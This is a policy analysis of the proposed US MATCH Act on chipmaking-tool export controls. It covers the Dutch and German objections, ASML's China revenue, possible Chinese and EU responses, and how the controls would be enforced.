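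Both chambers then had to agree on one text. The White House often uses this stage to have measures removed, and in 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign against an earlier chip bill. This time it has distanced itself from the bill. According to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a senior European official told Politico that the administration had answered Europe's complaints by saying the bill was Congress's idea.

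Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report of 3 December that he had signalled his support for the first time. A day later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that House and Senate leaders had also agreed to include the three bills in the defence bill. Her sources expected negotiators to release the text within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

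Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little, except that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools rather than face an outright ban. That resembles the House committee's approach. The final deadline is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives allies eight months, which could mean the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days plus the full extension. Allies could get another 60 days only under the first reading.

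### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue mainly that China is exploiting differences between American and allied rules. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from Rep. Michael Baumgartner's office, describes the bill as "closing critical gaps" in the controls. Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, says China uses American and allied equipment "to modernize its military and pursue global AI dominance". Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, wants the United States to close the loopholes while "standing shoulder to shoulder with our allies". Both statements appear in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

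They also have a practical reason for restricting whole companies instead of single fabs. A company such as SMIC could order equipment for an older fab, where the rules are looser, and later use it for advanced chips.

Fairness to American firms is another reason for the bills, whose opening clauses call for a "level global playing field". The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement as the "best and most sustainable path" and would have officials consider incentives for allies. Ricketts is less conciliatory in public. When Politico asked whether he would change the bill to protect European industry, he said no, arguing that the West has to stop arming China.

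Trade figures support part of this case. Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. Most of these sales were legal, because the machines either needed no licence under Dutch law or received one from the minister. "Loophole" here therefore often means a sale that the Netherlands knowingly allowed.

Amuse on X argues that the president already has the power he needs and that the bill would reduce his room to bargain. American law directs him to seek matching allied controls "to the extent possible", while the bill would hold him to a fixed standard and date. The article notes that the Netherlands let the EUV licence lapse in 2019 and took over control of two immersion models in 2024, both without such a law. These are good examples of pressure working, but pressure has not settled the dispute over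 servicing. A deadline could help there, provided the Dutch government believes Commerce would enforce it.

ChinaTalk expects the bill to make American controls almost permanent, because a later president could not undo them alone. That fits the Senate bill better than the House versions, which expire after five years. Under current practice, a president can suspend such controls himself. In 2025, Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended American restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. The Senate bill would write a similar rule into law for covered facilities, so he could not give it up in negotiations.

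### What would be legally new for Germany

The bill's backers rarely mention Germany. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a summary by a Washington advocacy group, names the Netherlands and Japan but not Germany, which falls under "other allied chipmaking tool suppliers". But the legal definition applies to any friendly country that produces covered equipment, a term that includes components. The House committee version directs officials to consider optics and lasers, the main products that Zeiss and Trumpf supply for scanners.

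For the first time, Germany would face a public American demand with a legal deadline. To meet it, the government would have to add items to the Export List, and BAFA would have to refuse most applications for China, or all of them under the Senate bill, instead of deciding each on its merits. The demand could cover spare parts for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which German companies can now send to China without a licence unless BAFA intervenes. It would also cover work by German engineers in Chinese fabs.

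If Germany did not comply, BIS could end the country's exemption from the December 2024 rules and require American licences for exports from Germany. A company exporting an item on the German or EU list would then need permission from both BAFA and BIS. The committee version requires BIS to write to the heads of companies that make covered equipment and components, setting out their obligations and the penalties. Zeiss and Trumpf could therefore receive such letters without the German government's involvement.

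The United States could establish authority over some German parts more easily than others. A Trumpf laser has control electronics, so the test based on chips would probably cover it. A Zeiss lens made only of glass and metal contains no chip and perhaps nothing American, so BIS would have to show that American technology, or a plant that depends on it, produced the lens. BIS could avoid having to prove this by controlling the scanner that the lens goes into, but that would not cover a replacement lens sent straight from Oberkochen to a Chinese fab.

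Under the House committee version, German policy could also lead to American restrictions on ASML. Officials have to certify that all allied suppliers have complied, so Germany's refusal alone would prevent certification. The export controls would then apply only to countries that fell short, but the servicing clause has no such limit. Read literally, it would require ASML to get American licences for servicing covered Chinese fabs even if the Netherlands had done everything Washington asked. The Senate bill avoids this by judging each country separately.

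## Why The Hague and Berlin resist broader controls

Dutch ministers have argued against the MATCH Act since May 2026, in The Hague, Washington, Beijing and Paris. The German government has said very little in public, so the European case against the bill comes mainly from the Dutch government, ASML and analysts who doubt the bill would work. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others.

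### Who decides about Dutch security

Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, objects mainly to how Washington is seeking its controls. He told parliament in May that the Netherlands had complained to Congress and the US government, particularly about the bill's extraterritorial parts, which would bind companies outside the United States (Bermingham, *Netherlands protests US proposal to further bar chip giant ASML*). In Washington on 23 June, he said the two countries shared the goal of keeping sensitive technology out of dangerous hands, but that he did not want their relationship to become "cooperation by force" (Reuters). By late autumn he was blunter, saying, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven" (Hindustan Times).

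The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. When the Dutch minister adds a machine to the national control list, he has to explain which risk to public security justifies it, and he answers to the Dutch parliament. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the same control, Dutch MPs could neither question the official responsible nor vote to change the rule.

The American reply is that the United States is only controlling its own technology. This is convincing for a laser that Cymer builds in California, which the US government can plainly forbid Cymer to export, but less so for a scanner whose only link to the United States is a chip in its electronics. The bill's sponsors can also point out that allies would have months to write their own rules first. Amuse on X, which opposes the bill from the American right, thinks this choice is worth little because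 those rules would have to produce the effect Congress prescribed, on the schedule it set.

Sovereignty is a good argument against Washington imposing its own controls on Dutch exports, but it has no bearing on whether an NXT:1980i is safe in a Chinese fab. The Dutch government could remove the sovereignty objection by adopting the American controls itself. It did something similar in 2024, when it took over the licensing of two older immersion models. Its case against the controls themselves therefore has to rest on their costs and effects.

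### What ASML earns in China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's revenue in 2025 range from 27% to 33%, mostly because they measure different things. ASML reports system sales, which are sales of machines, separately from services and upgrades. The two together make up total sales. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* gives China 33% of system sales in 2025, down from 41% in 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives it 29.1% of total sales. Combined with the worldwide amounts in ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, these percentages fit together:

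| 2025 | Worldwide | China's share | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| System sales | €24.5 billion | 33% | about €8.1 billion |
| Services and upgrades | €8.2 billion | about 17% (calculated) | about €1.4 billion (calculated) |
| Total sales | €32.7 billion | 29.1% | about €9.5 billion |

The calculated €1.4 billion is close to the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for the service revenue at stake, which suggests both percentages are right. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) overstates China's share by describing the 33% as a share of total sales. The 27% that CSIS uses matches neither measure.

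China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 19% in the first quarter of 2026, from 36% in the last quarter of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, expects about 20% for the whole year. Most of the fall comes from growth elsewhere. ASML (2026) forecasts total 2026 sales of €44 billion to €45 billion. If systems make up about 71% of that, as they did in the second and third quarters, system sales to China will be around €6.3 billion, about a fifth less than in 2025.

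IO+, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, says the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That is roughly all the revenue the company can expect from China this year, including services. The real loss should be smaller, because the bill would let ASML keep selling dry scanners to many Chinese fabs and supplying foreign-owned ones. JPMorgan's estimate of about 10% of ASML's revenue in 2028 seems more realistic.

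Even a loss of that size would matter in the Netherlands. Revenue from China helps pay for ASML's research, which cost €4.7 billion in 2025. ASML's suppliers would also lose orders. Zeiss is probably the most exposed German supplier, because ASML is the only customer for its EUV optics and also buys its other scanner lenses.

ASML's results weaken this argument. In October the company said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, although it intends to build 30% more EUV and immersion scanners in 2027. An immersion scanner that SMIC could no longer buy might therefore go to a chipmaker in South Korea or Taiwan, with the same Zeiss lens inside. Some of the unmet demand is presumably Chinese, so a ban would reduce demand as well as free up machines. ASML also cannot redirect its service work in China to another customer, and the boom in AI investment may not last. But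 for at least the next two years, a ban on new sales would probably cost ASML much less than one would expect from its Chinese revenue.

Companies outside the Netherlands would also lose business under broader controls. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

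In December 2025, China introduced a rule requiring its fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. CSIS describes the rule as part of a plan to reach 50% domestic tools by the end of the decade. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times.

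Lithography lags far behind. CSIS says Chinese scanners meet only about 1% of the country's needs. The authorities have had to give the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers so their fabs in China can keep importing foreign DUV machines.

Dassen argues that the bill would help Chinese scanner makers catch up. A toolmaker improves its machines by selling them to fabs, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. As long as a Chinese fab can buy an immersion scanner from ASML, it has little reason to use a worse local one, even if the government wants it to. A ban would take away that choice and give Chinese toolmakers customers who have to help them improve.

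A servicing ban could also help them. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein thinks the abandoned machines would probably go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make scanners. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

The bill's supporters can answer that China decided long ago to replace foreign tools. It adopted the 50% rule four months before the bill appeared, and engineers in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype by early 2025. If China is already spending as much as it usefully can on replacing foreign tools, a ban would add little to that effort.

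Chinese companies have made more progress in etching and deposition, where the United States cut off advanced fabs in 2022, than in immersion lithography, where ASML could keep selling. This may be because bans encourage local suppliers or because scanners are harder to build, and the trade figures do not show which explanation is right.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, seems less worried than the political campaign implies. In October he told investors that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "pretty low". Without access to some of ASML's tools, he said, China would have "a lot more motivation, but it's still a very, very long way to go" (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*). He has reason to reassure shareholders and ASML has reason to alarm Congress, but the two messages are compatible, because a ban could speed up a Chinese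 rival that is still many years away.

Much then depends on how far ahead each government looks. American supporters of broader controls want to limit how many AI processors China makes in the next few years. SMIC uses its DUV machines to make processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Industry insiders put the yield from this method at about 40%, against a usual 80%, so a fab needs twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. That makes the number of scanners very important. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as in late 2023. For someone who believes that AI will decide the balance of power before the late 2030s, capping that number could be justified even if it gives China a stronger toolmaking industry by then. The trade-off looks much worse for the Netherlands, because its most valuable company could be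 selling scanners for decades.

### Chinese retaliation

The Dutch learned in 2025 how quickly China can retaliate. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. In late September 2025 the United States issued its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they hold at least a 50% stake. Wingtech was on the blacklist, so the rule threatened Nexperia.

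The Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management at almost the same time, citing risks to Europe's technological security. CSIS attributes the decision partly to American pressure. China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's products. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but packages most of the finished chips in China, so the ban also blocked chips made from European wafers. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to stop production in Mexico.

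The Netherlands later suspended its intervention, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year as part of a deal with China, but the Dutch were still left with the dispute. Court measures still keep Nexperia's Chinese managers out and limit Wingtech's voting rights, according to ABC Color's *El ministro neerlandés de Exteriores visita China en plena disputa* (2026). On 4 November 2026 Wingtech rejected a proposal to split the company and disclosed that Nexperia was claiming $2 billion from it for alleged business irregularities. Later that month a Dutch court allowed its appointed administrators to look for outside investors. Wingtech said it would appeal, according to UA.News' *China calls on Netherlands to support supply chain stability*.

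The Nexperia dispute is only partial evidence of how China would respond to broader controls on scanners. China was responding to a European government taking control of a Chinese-owned company, a much more direct attack on its interests than refusing an export licence. Three days after the Netherlands published its first scanner rule in 2023, China announced that it would require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, but it said the measure was not aimed at any particular country. It has since restricted other critical minerals. The Dutch extensions of 2024 and 2025 did not cause a crisis comparable to the one over Nexperia.

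China could retaliate more easily now. In April 2026 it issued its Regulations on Industrial Chain and Supply Chain Security, which took effect immediately. According to CSIS, they combined tools such as export controls and countermeasures against foreign sanctions into one framework. CSIS expects the MATCH Act to speed up the use of these tools and warns that China could single out the Netherlands, because the EU has no common licensing agency to take the blame. Germany also has reason to worry because its carmakers sell and buy so much in China.

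An American supporter of the bill could reply that China finds it harder to punish several countries acting together than one alone, and that an ally that gives in to such threats lets Beijing decide what Europe may control. Both points have some force, but the first would be more persuasive if the United States promised to share the losses from Chinese retaliation. The bills mention incentives for allies but do not commit Washington to replacing lost minerals or to keeping a rule in place when China offers something for its withdrawal. After the affiliates rule, the Dutch government has good reason to ask for such a commitment.

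A full trade conflict would also damage the chip production that China's government is trying to expand, because Chinese fabs depend on Dutch parts and software. Any retaliation would therefore most likely target an industry where China has more leverage, such as cars, while ASML kept selling whatever the controls still allowed.

### American chips for Chinese customers

European critics find it hypocritical that the United States wants to block Dutch machines while some American companies sell AI chips to China. Sales figures lend this criticism some support. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. That is slightly more than ASML's system sales to China in the third quarter.

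But the American position is changing. The Trump administration allows sales of the H200, an older Nvidia AI processor, to China case by case, though Nvidia says it has stopped selling the chip there. The defence bill that would carry the MATCH Act is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to track advanced chips sent abroad. The charge of hypocrisy therefore applies more to the president than to the members of Congress who support all three bills.

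The products also differ in how long they are useful. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power and becomes outdated within a few years, while an immersion scanner can print chips for decades. A government could therefore reasonably allow some chip sales while restricting the machines, especially if the chips reduce Chinese demand for Huawei's processors. This difference does not fully answer the Dutch complaint, because an H200 gives a Chinese AI company useful computing power today, while a scanner in a fab that makes car chips may never do so.

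### Russia comes first

Dutch ministers see Russia as the more urgent danger. Before a European foreign ministers' meeting in early December, the government warned that Russia was increasingly willing to take risks against NATO members (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). From this point of view, a quarrel with Washington over Chinese fabs uses up goodwill that Europe needs for Ukraine and its own defence.

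Concern about Russia is a weak argument against the controls, because the Netherlands can have that concern and still refuse licences to SMIC. In 2024 NATO's members, including the Netherlands and Germany, jointly called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war because of the materials and parts it supplies, so American officials can argue that weakening China's industry helps Europe too. That argument is limited, since most weapons do not need chips made with multiple patterning.

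Russia matters more to the bargaining because European governments need American weapons and intelligence to counter it. CSIS notes that they may fear losing this support, or facing higher tariffs, if they do not comply. The Dutch government therefore has strong reason to oppose the bill early, try to persuade Congress to change it, and avoid open defiance if it passes.

### Memory and car chips

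The AI boom has caused a shortage of memory. Data centres will buy about 70% of all memory chips in 2026, according to forecasts that CSIS cites, and prices rose by around 90% in the first quarter. China's CXMT makes DRAM, and YMTC makes NAND, memory that keeps data when the power is off. Both rely heavily on ASML's machines, and the bill would cut off sales and servicing to their fabs, among others. If their output fell, Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron could raise prices further for buyers of phones and servers. Higher prices would also affect European governments, as the European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within seven years.

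Ordinary chips could also become scarcer. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, according to Hindustan Times. It could not expand that production without new immersion scanners.

A ban on sales would probably do little to reduce the supply of memory chips before the end of the decade, because CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold a three-year stockpile of DUV machines. Any scanners that ASML sold to Samsung or Micron instead would add to supply elsewhere, once those companies had fabs to put them in. A servicing ban would do more harm, because it would reduce output from machines that are already running without freeing any scanners for other chipmakers.

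American supporters of the bill can also respond that limiting CXMT is one way to limit Chinese AI, because AI processors need large amounts of fast memory. They would add that the Nexperia crisis showed the risk of depending on China for cheap chips, and that buying more of them would increase that risk. The need for fast memory explains why Congress wants to restrict CXMT's most advanced lines, but not why ASML should stop repairing a scanner that makes memory for televisions.

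### Cooperation while lobbying

Sjoerdsma lobbied against the MATCH Act in Washington on 23 June and signed the declaration that made the Netherlands a member of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, an under-secretary of state, leads the group, which also includes Japan and South Korea. Taiwan has endorsed it without signing, and the EU may join later. Reuters called Dutch membership an important win for American technology diplomacy.

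The Netherlands has also kept widening its own controls. In April 2026, the month the MATCH Act appeared in Congress, the Netherlands and Germany both accepted further EU commitments. The resulting additions to the EU list took effect on 20 November, six days before Sjoerdsma attacked the bill in parliament. Both governments are prepared to control more items if they can choose them with their European partners and decide on each licence themselves.

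American critics can fairly say that this process is slow and has avoided the hardest questions. As far as is publicly known, neither the Netherlands nor Germany has offered to block exports of older immersion scanners to all of China or to stop servicing equipment in advanced fabs there. Pax Silica could give the allies a place to discuss both, but its supply-chain declaration does not oblige members to block exports.

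### The campaign of November and December 2026

The Dutch campaign became urgent on 12 November, when the Republican chairmen of three House committees called for adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Six days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had told POLITICO the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners.

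The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, then travelled to China from 23 to 25 November. The two countries had been trying to repair relations since the summer. In July Sjoerdsma had gone to Beijing to "put an end to the recent period of disagreement", which was partly over Nexperia and ASML, according to NL Times' *Netherlands tried to settle Nexperia, ASML disputes on trade visit to China* (2026). Officials had also discussed export controls earlier in November. Berendsen met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the vice premier Ding Xuexiang, who asked the Netherlands to help keep supply chains stable.

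Berendsen told reporters in Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," and said the Netherlands would always make its own decisions. Chinese state media presented the visit as a sign that the new Dutch government wanted to move away from American influence. Global Times' *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties* (2026) quotes a Chinese professor who says the Netherlands now puts economic cooperation first. The Dutch record on export controls does not support that reading, but by making the statement in Beijing, Berendsen made it easier for the bill's sponsors to argue that allies will not act unless Congress forces them.

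On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the government would resist the bill and described it as a threat to Europe's most valuable company. The Netherlands had already asked EU ambassadors that week for a coordinated European response. France backed the Dutch and began to consider measures in case the bill passed, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing Bloomberg.

EU trade ministers had the matter on their agenda in Brussels on 30 November. The next day, The Hague Insider reported that major EU countries and the European Commission supported the Dutch, and that Brussels was preparing for possible retaliation. At the Paris technology meeting a few days later, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called for controls to be agreed rather than imposed, a position that leaves room for stricter controls if Washington negotiates them.

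Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. Reuters' *Le Premier ministre néerlandais qualifie de « extrêmement imprudentes » les mesures américaines envisagées* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. Two days later Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). By then the bill's sponsors had won the approval of the last committee chairman they needed. Jetten also plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, but Congress may have voted by then.

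### What Europe could do if the bill passes

The easiest option is to ask Trump not to enforce the MATCH Act. In January 2025 he told the Justice Department not to enforce a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and he kept extending the delay. Not enforcing the MATCH Act could be even simpler. The TikTok law applied directly to companies, which had to trust that the government would not fine them later. The MATCH Act instead requires the Commerce Department to write new rules for exports from allied countries, and ASML has no new rules to follow until the department publishes them.

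The House bill is meant to prevent this. Amuse on X points out that its text expressly forbids officials to use the waiver to accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect. An administration that ignored the deadline would openly break the law and anger senior members of both parties. Trump would probably also want something in return, perhaps on trade or servicing, and he or his successor could change course at any time. That would make it hard for ASML to plan production or sign long service contracts.

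The second option is the Blocking Statute, an EU regulation of 1996 that the EU adopted mainly against American sanctions on Cuba. It works through a list of foreign laws. The Commission can add a law to the list unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, and in 2018 it took two months to add American sanctions on Iran. Once a law is on the list:

- EU companies may not comply with it, unless the Commission gives them permission because disobeying would seriously harm them or the EU.
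- Courts in the EU do not recognise foreign judgments based on it.
- EU companies can sue for damages that its application causes them.

Under the statute, ASML would have to break either European or American law if the Dutch minister approved the sale of an NXT:1980i to SMIC and BIS forbade it. European fines are modest (up to €500,000 in Germany), while the United States could cut off the supply of Cymer's lasers. ASML would have a strong case for asking the Commission's permission to comply with the American order. The right to damages would be of little use to ASML because it owns Cymer, one of the companies that would be carrying out that order.

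Chinese customers might gain more from the EU's blocking statute than ASML would. In a 2021 case between Iran's Bank Melli and Deutsche Telekom, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer can rely on the statute in a civil court when a European company ends a contract to comply with a foreign law the statute lists. SMIC could use the same argument if ASML stopped servicing its scanners. The statute also failed to keep most large European companies in Iran after 2018, because they valued the American market more.

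The anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, targets governments instead of companies. It applies when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act appears to fit this definition unusually well, because it sets a deadline for allies to change their export controls and spells out what happens if they do not. The procedure has several steps:

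1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The Council decides whether there is coercion, normally within eight weeks. This takes a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 member states with 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block it.
3. The Commission tries to negotiate an end to the coercion.
4. If that fails, the EU can retaliate, for example with tariffs, limits on American services and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. The response has to be proportionate to the damage.

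The first two steps take about six months, longer than the Senate's basic deadline of 150 days but shorter than the House's 240. If the House version became law, the EU could start the procedure then and reach a decision before Commerce had to act.

Retaliating against the United States would also hurt Europe. The EU could restrict exports of scanners to American chipmakers, which have no alternative to ASML for EUV, but this would hurt the company it was trying to protect. ASML earned about 16% of its 2025 revenue in the United States, according to CSIS. Tariffs or limits on American technology companies would spread the cost to European consumers and industries outside the chip sector, and Trump could respond with tariffs of his own or by withholding military support. Germany's position would matter a great deal in the Council because of its population and because its carmakers would be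 an obvious target for American tariffs.

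## Why enforcement depends on allied governments

If the MATCH Act passes and the Dutch government does not follow it, the Commerce Department can write rules for ASML, but Dutch Customs will still be the agency that inspects exports from the Netherlands. More basically, the United States needs its allies because it makes only some of the tools a Chinese fab needs, and the fab can buy alternatives to many of those from sellers in other countries.

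### A fab is only as fast as its scarcest step

A fab can finish only as many wafers as its slowest step can process, so adding etching machines does not raise output if the scanners are already running at full capacity.

A hypothetical fab has scanners that can process 10,000 wafers a month and etching machines that can process 13,000, so it finishes 10,000. The owner wants to buy enough of both to reach 15,000. Only one company in the world sells the scanners, while an American and a Japanese company sell equally good etching machines.

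| What happens | Scanner capacity | Etching capacity | Wafers finished per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fab buys everything it wants | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The scanner maker's government blocks the sale | 10,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Only the United States blocks etching machines | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| The United States and Japan both block them | 15,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| No expansion; scanners lose servicing and run 75% of the time, not 90% | 8,333 | 13,000 | 8,333 |
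| No expansion; etching machines lose servicing, with the same effect | 10,000 | 10,833 | 10,000 |

If only the United States restricts sales of etching machines, the fab buys from the Japanese company instead of the American one and loses nothing. If the etching machines lose servicing, the fab has enough spare capacity to maintain its output unless the machines run less than about 69% of the time.

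Chipmaking tools are not fully interchangeable, because a fab needs months to adjust its process to a different supplier's machine. EUV machines are the only tools that clearly have a single supplier. Nikon also makes immersion scanners, so a Dutch ban on those works better if Japan joins. In etching and deposition, Chinese toolmakers are now good enough at some steps to weaken even a joint ban.

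### What the toolmakers sold to restricted companies

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025 by the House Select Committee on the CCP, provides the most detailed public evidence on mismatched rules. The US House of Representatives set up the committee to investigate China's ruling Communist Party and recommend policy. The committee's own staff carried out the study, and the committee wants much wider controls, so it had an interest in the findings.

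Over 11 months, the committee's staff collected sales and licensing data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML, which together sell more than 80% of the world's chipmaking equipment. The data cover the companies' financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed that the companies' figures were accurate and did not adjust for their different financial years. It does not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

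Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. This was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. China's share was highest at Tokyo Electron, at 44%, compared with 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

The committee then counted sales to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. In 2024, the three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million of equipment, Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56% since 2022, while the other two companies' combined total had more than tripled. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) attributes the difference to inconsistent American, Japanese and Dutch rules.

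Tokyo Electron's case looks like the etching example, because it competes directly with the American companies. ASML's sales did not replace American ones, since no American company makes immersion scanners. In ASML's case, the gap consisted of sales that the Dutch government chose to allow and that only it could readily have stopped. The committee also used "restricted" broadly, including companies from a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies and a Treasury list that limits American investment, neither of which bans exports.

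The American companies differed less from ASML and Tokyo Electron by another of the committee's measures. It counted 2024 sales to every company listed by February 2025, including those not yet listed when they bought the tools. These customers provided 20% of worldwide revenue at two of the American toolmakers and 19% at ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. The American companies had therefore relied on much the same group of buyers, but had sold to more of them before Washington listed them.

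Lam Research is the clearest example. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies on the US blacklist fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies not blacklisted until later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects the new customers were standing in for the old ones. If so, the weakness is in blacklists themselves and would remain even if the Netherlands and Japan copied every American entry the day it appeared.

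Washington also approved many exports to companies on its own list. One toolmaker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 110 applications, refused 22, and returned or had not yet decided the rest. For a second toolmaker, it approved 39 of 66 and refused 5. The committee thinks these exports were very likely not advanced tools. Even so, Dutch officials can fairly point out that BIS also judged sales to SMIC case by case.

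### Stockpiling and diversion

China bought 26% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. Its share of dry scanners rose from 36% to 64% over the same period. These are shares of units, and they exaggerate ASML's dependence on China because the far more expensive EUV machines all go elsewhere. China's share can also rise because other customers buy less.

Orders for a single model are stronger evidence of stockpiling. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero. For much of that time, Chinese fabs making ordinary chips could still buy the NXT:1980i without a licence. Chinese companies could see that the American and Dutch governments were discussing more controls, and they had almost a year to buy before the Dutch control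 took effect.

In October 2024, the committee's leaders warned the Dutch and Japanese governments in private letters that if joint controls "take a year or more to update, their effectiveness will be eroded". The NXT:1980i figures support this warning. A machine bought before a control takes effect can work for decades, so a one-year delay weakens the control for more than a year.

A buyer can also order a scanner for a fab that makes 28 nm chips and later use it to make 7 nm-class chips. The committee writes that Chinese companies "could be diverting" the NXT:1980i in this way, but it documents no case. Chinese companies do have the opportunity. For example, the memory maker CXMT bought from four of the five toolmakers, and an unrestricted sister company with the same ultimate owner bought from all five.

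Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that only countrywide restrictions can close such gaps. In *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he argues that lists of companies cannot keep up with China's building programme and its complicated corporate structures. The evidence on Lam supports him. But a countrywide rule works only if every country that makes a comparable tool adopts it, so it makes the United States more dependent on its allies.

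For tools that remain legal to sell, the committee also proposes requiring toolmakers to sell only to the final user, notify BIS of exports, inspect the fabs regularly and fit suitable machines with location tracking. Tracking would not detect a scanner that stays in place but is used to make different chips, so someone would still have to inspect the fab.

### What only the home government can do

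Before approving a sale, Dutch officials can ask their embassy and intelligence services about the buyer. Neither Dutch nor American officials can enter a Chinese fab without permission. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs the Chinese government's cooperation for its checks in China. Since October 2022, BIS has threatened to restrict exports to companies whose government blocks these checks.

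The authorities have much stronger powers at home. Dutch Customs can open a crate at Schiphol airport and inspect an exporter's records. In Germany, regional customs offices audit exporters, and the customs investigation bureau in Cologne can monitor suspects' post and telephone calls if a court agrees. Deliberately breaking export rules can bring up to six years in prison in the Netherlands, and up to five in Germany for most unlicensed exports of dual-use items.

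American investigators cannot conduct searches or make arrests in Veldhoven or Oberkochen themselves and must ask the local authorities to do so. They can demand documents from ASML's American subsidiaries and fine the company. Dutch customs officers check for a Dutch licence and cannot legally hold a shipment because it lacks an American one.

A Rotterdam trial shows how much enforcement depends on local police work. On 10 July 2025, a court there sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with a contact in Russia. He had worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including at ASML and the chipmaker NXP. Prosecutors said he had copied files from both companies' servers to portable drives, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Court Sentences Russian to 3 Years for Sharing Microchip Technology* (2025).

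The court convicted the former ASML employee of computer intrusion and of illegally providing technical assistance to Russia. It sentenced him to three years, less than it might have, because it found no proof that anyone had paid him (Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025)). NXP said it had cooperated with the prosecutors. The Moscow Times describes the recipient as Russian intelligence, whereas the Associated Press (2025) mentions only a person in Russia.

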